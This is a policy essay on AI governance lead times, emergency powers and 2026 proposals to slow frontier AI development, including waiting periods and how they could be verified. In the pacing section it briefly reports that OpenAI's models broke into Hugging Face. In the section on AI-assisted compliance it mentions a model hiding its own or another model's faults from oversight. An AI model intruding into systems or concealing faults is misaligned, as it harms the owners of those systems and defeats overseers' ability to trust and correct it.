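The case for information duties is convincing because they are cheap and useful under almost any later policy, but the case for nearly unlimited spending is weaker. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure's cost. That reasoning would support almost any programme, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. Skilled staff are also scarce, whatever the budget.

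Supporters of strict rules think the plan does too little, but Bullock (2026) replies that it still improves on the present. Libertarians worry that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them. He answers that companies may prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action, but admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers.

Readers who replied to Bullock on AI Frontiers raised two further problems. One is how a government will know when to use its options, especially if harm builds up through millions of small automated decisions, none serious enough to sue over. The other is political control. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and one reader thought this would make it harder to build an expert staff.

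The first problem is more fundamental, and triggers solve it only if somebody keeps them up to date. Winter and Bullock also deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because they fear abuse, so a government that followed it might detect a dangerous model early and still lack the legal power to stop its release.

### When is it better to wait?

Waiting is valuable when it allows a better decision later. In finance, a company has a "real option" when it can make an investment but does not have to, so it can delay the decision until it knows more. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies this idea to regulators, who can hold back today and still act later with more information.

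An invented example shows when this works. A rule would cost society 40 units, and there is a 50% chance that a new technology will cause 100 units of harm, all of which the rule would prevent. Adopting the rule now has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 100 − 40, or 10. If the regulator waits, learns whether the danger is real, and adopts the rule only if it is, the expected benefit is 0.5 × (100 − 40), or 30.

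This assumes that no harm happens during the wait. If a dangerous technology causes *L* units of harm before the rule takes effect, the expected benefit of waiting falls to 0.5 × (60 − *L*). At *L* = 40 the benefit is 10, the same as acting now, and at higher values of *L* waiting is worse. Harm continues while officials write the rule, so preparing in advance reduces *L* by shortening the lead time.

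Rinehart and the supporters of radical optionality both want to keep choices open and expect detailed early rules to go wrong. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers made largely obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

Rinehart disagrees with Winter and Bullock about whether the government already has the ability to act. Rinehart lists more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with powers over consumer protection and product recalls, and concludes that the government can wait. Winter and Bullock think it still has to build that ability, which takes years. Their argument is more convincing for the most advanced models, because none of the older powers clearly lets a US agency test a model before release.

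Rinehart says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risk, which fits well with reporting duties and government testing. But detection helps only if someone can respond in time, and waiting has no value if the first harm is irreversible, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights.

Dickinson and Frazier go further than Rinehart and say that doing nothing may be best, because courts can adapt existing law. But they accept temporary statutes for new risks that affect society as a whole, so the disagreement is largely about whether legislators should write those statutes before or after the risk appears.

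### Preparing for a crisis

Much like Leicht, Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that binding international rules on frontier AI may become feasible only after a visible disaster. A disaster leaves people less time to decide, makes it harder for opponents to block a decision, and makes cooperation look more attractive. Crises often produce rules, but the quality of those rules depends heavily on the technical and institutional work done beforehand. Countries that did none of this work have to accept what others prepared.

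Chatham House cites Chernobyl, where nuclear guidelines were ready before the accident, and the 2008 financial crisis, after which governments made banks hold more capital. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a federal agency for consumer financial products in 2007. Few politicians took much interest until the banks failed in 2008, and in July 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which her proposal helped shape. But these are all cases in which preparation helped, and nobody has counted the proposals that were never taken up.

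Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, thinks the emergency has already arrived and wants Congress and the states to act now. Her plan combines several recent proposals:

- Statutes would put clear duties on companies, such as keeping a working off switch for their most powerful models.
- Developers would have to prove that a model meets safety standards, and independent testers would check.
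- Technical and security experts would write those standards to a deadline, which is six months in Senator Mark Kelly's version.
- An expert agency with its own funding would enforce the rules, with defaults that start automatically if it misses a deadline.
- Citizens and state attorneys general could also sue, so enforcement would not depend on the agency alone.

Kornbluh's plan differs from radical optionality mainly in how much it leaves to officials. Winter and Bullock want regulators to have flexible authority, while Kornbluh wants specific duties in the statute because she expects companies to capture the regulator and presidents to control it. Both of her concerns are reasonable, but specific duties are harder to correct, as the computing thresholds show.

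Kornbluh's deadlines would speed up only what happens after Congress passes the law, and passing it may take years. The US government's AI testing centre also has little money. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

### Can AI speed up lawmaking?

AI can already write a usable first draft of a simple law. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that a councillor had proposed exactly as ChatGPT wrote it. The council did not know that ChatGPT had written it.

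This could help countries that have too few legal drafters, a possibility that Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, discusses in The Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI*. She says AI tools work best where a country has put all its laws online, as the UK has. Much of the Caribbean has not, so a tool may rely on news stories about the law instead of the law itself. A drafter must also understand the society the law is for and check everything the tool produces.

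Even instant drafting would save little time in most of the processes described so far. In the invented example of an unprepared committee, drafting took six of 42 months. AI could help with some of the other steps, such as sorting public comments or finding conflicts with older laws. But it can't create a legislative majority for a rule or shorten a legally required waiting period, and people affected by a rule still need time to understand it and object.

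AI may also slow consultations. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software. A language model can word each fake comment differently, which makes the fakes much harder to remove.

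AI might save more time after a rule is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by O'Keefe and Frazier for AI systems that check whether companies comply, write their transparency reports and detect safety incidents. The proposal's supporters accept that this needs considerably better AI. It would also need protection against a model that hides its own faults or another model's.

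### The dangers of emergency powers

A body with the power to act faster can also make mistakes faster. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and the US government decided the next month to vaccinate the whole population. Officials stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and some of those vaccinated had developed a rare form of paralysis.

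False alarms will be common if dangerous models are rare. Suppose ten out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches all ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The test will raise about 60 alarms, 50 of them false. Automatically banning every flagged model would block about 50 safe ones, and officials would soon learn to ignore the alarm. A two-week delay for closer testing would be much easier to defend. The first response to a trigger should therefore usually be mild and reversible, unless the possible harm is so large that a two-week delay would not be enough.

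Officials can also misuse a power they need. The Coronavirus Act let police detain people who might be infectious. In May 2020 prosecutors reviewed the first 44 cases under the Act and found that every charge was wrong, because there was no evidence that the people charged might be infected. The police had probably misunderstood a hastily passed law.

Winter and Bullock describe what they see as deliberate abuse of powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries. They write that the US government appeared to use these powers in a contract dispute with Anthropic to punish the company for its legal negotiating position. The government took or threatened measures such as cutting Anthropic out of military supply chains and forcing it to change a model. A government might need the same measures in a real emergency, so removing the powers would not fully solve the problem. Winter and Bullock suggest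 requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That might prevent some abuses, but an official could still misuse a power by sending a letter.

Temporary powers sometimes become permanent. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The National Security Agency used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and the public learned of this only in 2013. Presidents can renew a national emergency every year, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later.

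Expiry dates do sometimes work. Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers ended on schedule in March 2022, after two years in which Parliament had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. By then the threat was less urgent and the powers were unpopular. An AI emergency might not end so clearly, because models keep improving and officials could always point to a new danger. Legislators can make automatic renewal less likely by requiring a fresh vote each time and requiring the government to publish how often it used the power and what it found.

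## Would slowing AI development give institutions enough time?

A governance body can act in time if it works faster or if the danger arrives later. Several proposals from 2026 would delay the danger by slowing the development of the most advanced AI. The most specific would have a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is long enough for a company decision or an emergency order, but far too short for a federal evidence rule, a model law or most treaties.

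### From an open letter to a ban

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

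The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier to sign. Nolan (2026) reported the next day, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that senior executives had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. A rough count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, found the letter too soft. He argued that a bridge would close immediately if experts disagreed this widely about its safety.

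Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and then made more detailed proposals. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
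2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.
4. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could make this wait much longer.
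5. The government could block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the postponement helped the company move more staff to security and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Even a few weeks can therefore help a company that already knows how it will use them.

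Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The article objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

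### What 60 to 90 days would buy

If a waiting period stopped all progress at the frontier, 60 days would delay a 1.5-fold increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months (2^(2/3.6) ≈ 1.5). Ninety days would delay a 1.8-fold increase. With METR's older doubling time of seven months, the increases would be only 1.2-fold and 1.3-fold. These figures are new calculations from METR's doubling times and do not appear in any of the proposals.

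In practice, a company would keep doing research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse, so one wait would hold research back by less than this. But the delays would add up if the company had to wait after every new model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the total effect.

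| Wait after each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both analyses use models of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Lifland's post, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland stresses that the estimates are the middle of a very wide range. Both analyses find that the wait would gain months, while Amodei hoped in September for "an extra year or two". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through thick fog near a cliff, and argues that the car should stop, not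 slow down a little. If AI reaches a critical level after six more generations of Claude, as Häggström assumes, waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

The next table compares a single 90-day wait with processes from the earlier sections.

| Process | Time taken | Length in 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| US ruling that a robocall law covers AI voices | 18 days | 0.2 |
| Anthropic's correction of its safety policy | At most 37 days | 0.4 |
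| Two nuclear accident treaties after Chernobyl | 5 months | 1.7 |
| EU amendment postponing its high-risk AI rules | 8 months | 2.7 |
| California's SB 53 | Almost 12 months | 4 |
| Drafting a uniform act | At least 24 months | At least 8 |
| Federal Rule of Evidence 707, if nothing else goes wrong | 74 months | 25 |

A 90-day wait would also leave time for outside testing. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and its study inside Anthropic took 11 weeks. Either would fit into 90 days, but only the time-horizon measurement would fit into 14 days.

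The wait would do little about dangers that begin when a company releases a model. Amodei's fourth principle restricts using a model for AI research, so during the wait a company could still sell a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Only the separate power to block releases would prevent that sale.

Slow institutions would gain much more from slower progress than from a single pause. At the current pace, a 90-day pause in all progress would cut the growth in task length during a three-year rulemaking from 1,024-fold to about 575-fold. Halving the pace throughout would cut it to 32-fold, which is still a lot for rulemakers to anticipate.

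### Would the rules protect the companies that want them?

VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the plan from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

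Sacks also criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ training operations because it is about 100 times lower than the computing power behind the leading models and because smaller developers would find the costs harder to bear (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He has a good case against that number, since the EU's identical threshold already covers many models that are not at the frontier. A higher threshold would address much of this objection.

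The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, but a wait that applies only to significantly more capable models mainly holds back the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the federal law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company looking for protection from regulation would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

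*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, but a company that slows down alone can lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a situation in which each company does better by racing, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. A private agreement to slow down may be illegal, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, pointed to such antitrust problems.

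Anthropic's conduct supports both sides. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, but the company has adopted 14. This shows how strong the competitive pressure is, and also that the company could do more without a law if it accepted the competitive disadvantage. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Amodei's concern about AI had not led him to delay Anthropic's share offering.

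### Competition with China

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei acknowledges US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. A five-month delay, Lifland's higher estimate, would use up most of a six-month lead.

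Amodei replies that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as tighter export controls, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. This argument works for a delay of a few months. But the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is longer than the lead he describes, so it would require either much more effective export controls or an agreement with China.

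Lifland would first seek an international agreement to slow AI development, arguing that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, longer than any American lead would last. In this view, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate the agreement. If China refuses, American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing.

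The time needed to negotiate a treaty is a major problem for this plan. Demanding arms treaties have taken years, and if an American pause lasted as long as the START talks, the United States would lose its lead long before anyone signed. A short, informal understanding between the American and Chinese governments would be much quicker, though also easier to break. They have made a modest start with a White House step to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei mentions in a footnote.

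### How could anyone check?

A missile is hard to hide, but a company can use a new model for research on its own computers without anyone outside noticing. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a procedure for checking a wait:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a version of the model and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights.
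2. For a fixed number of days, staff may use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training of the model itself can continue.
3. If a developer wrongly claims that a model isn't capable enough for the rule to apply, it pays a penalty.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early, for instance to fight a harmful model that is already causing damage. A public body then confirms or cancels that decision.

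The fingerprint would show that a particular version existed by a certain date, so a company could not backdate it. It would not show that nobody had used the model. To check that, an auditor would need reliable records of what runs on the company's computers and staff who could report a breach safely. Evaluators with employee-like access would help, but Karpf objected to the September version of this idea because the bank examiners Amodei used as his example have serious government penalties behind them. The November plan partly answers this objection by giving the government the power to block training and releases.

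Checking an agreement with China would be even harder, since neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors this kind of access. This makes the July letter more realistic than it may look, because its signatories asked for the tools first.

### The cost of waiting

A slowdown also delays whatever good AI would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

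If a wait delayed a hypothetical cure by 90 days, and the cure would save a million lives a year, about 250,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived. The wait would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by more than 0.025 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is will also disagree about the wait. Sacks told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, CBS News, 2026).

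How much people would lose from a slowdown also depends on what the rule delays. If it delayed only the use of a new model for AI research, doctors and scientists could start using the model straight away, and only its successors would come later. People would lose much more from a pause on all advanced development, as in the Sanders and Casar bill.

### A pacing law has a lead time too

Any of these laws would have to pass Congress before it could slow AI development. In September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they could pass a bill over the next few years, though the White House might not welcome it. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds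 vote in each house.

If Congress started in January 2027 and worked as quickly as California did on SB 53, its law would take effect in January 2028. At the current pace, task length would have grown another tenfold by then. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027. A law that took effect a year later would miss part of the acceleration it was meant to slow, and an agency would still need staff who could tell which models the law covers.

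Congress could save some of this time by first giving an existing agency a reserve power to impose a waiting period. Companies could also design the procedure now, as John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, urged when he signed the July letter. So far the only waiting period in effect is Anthropic's 14 days, which Amodei describes as an experiment.
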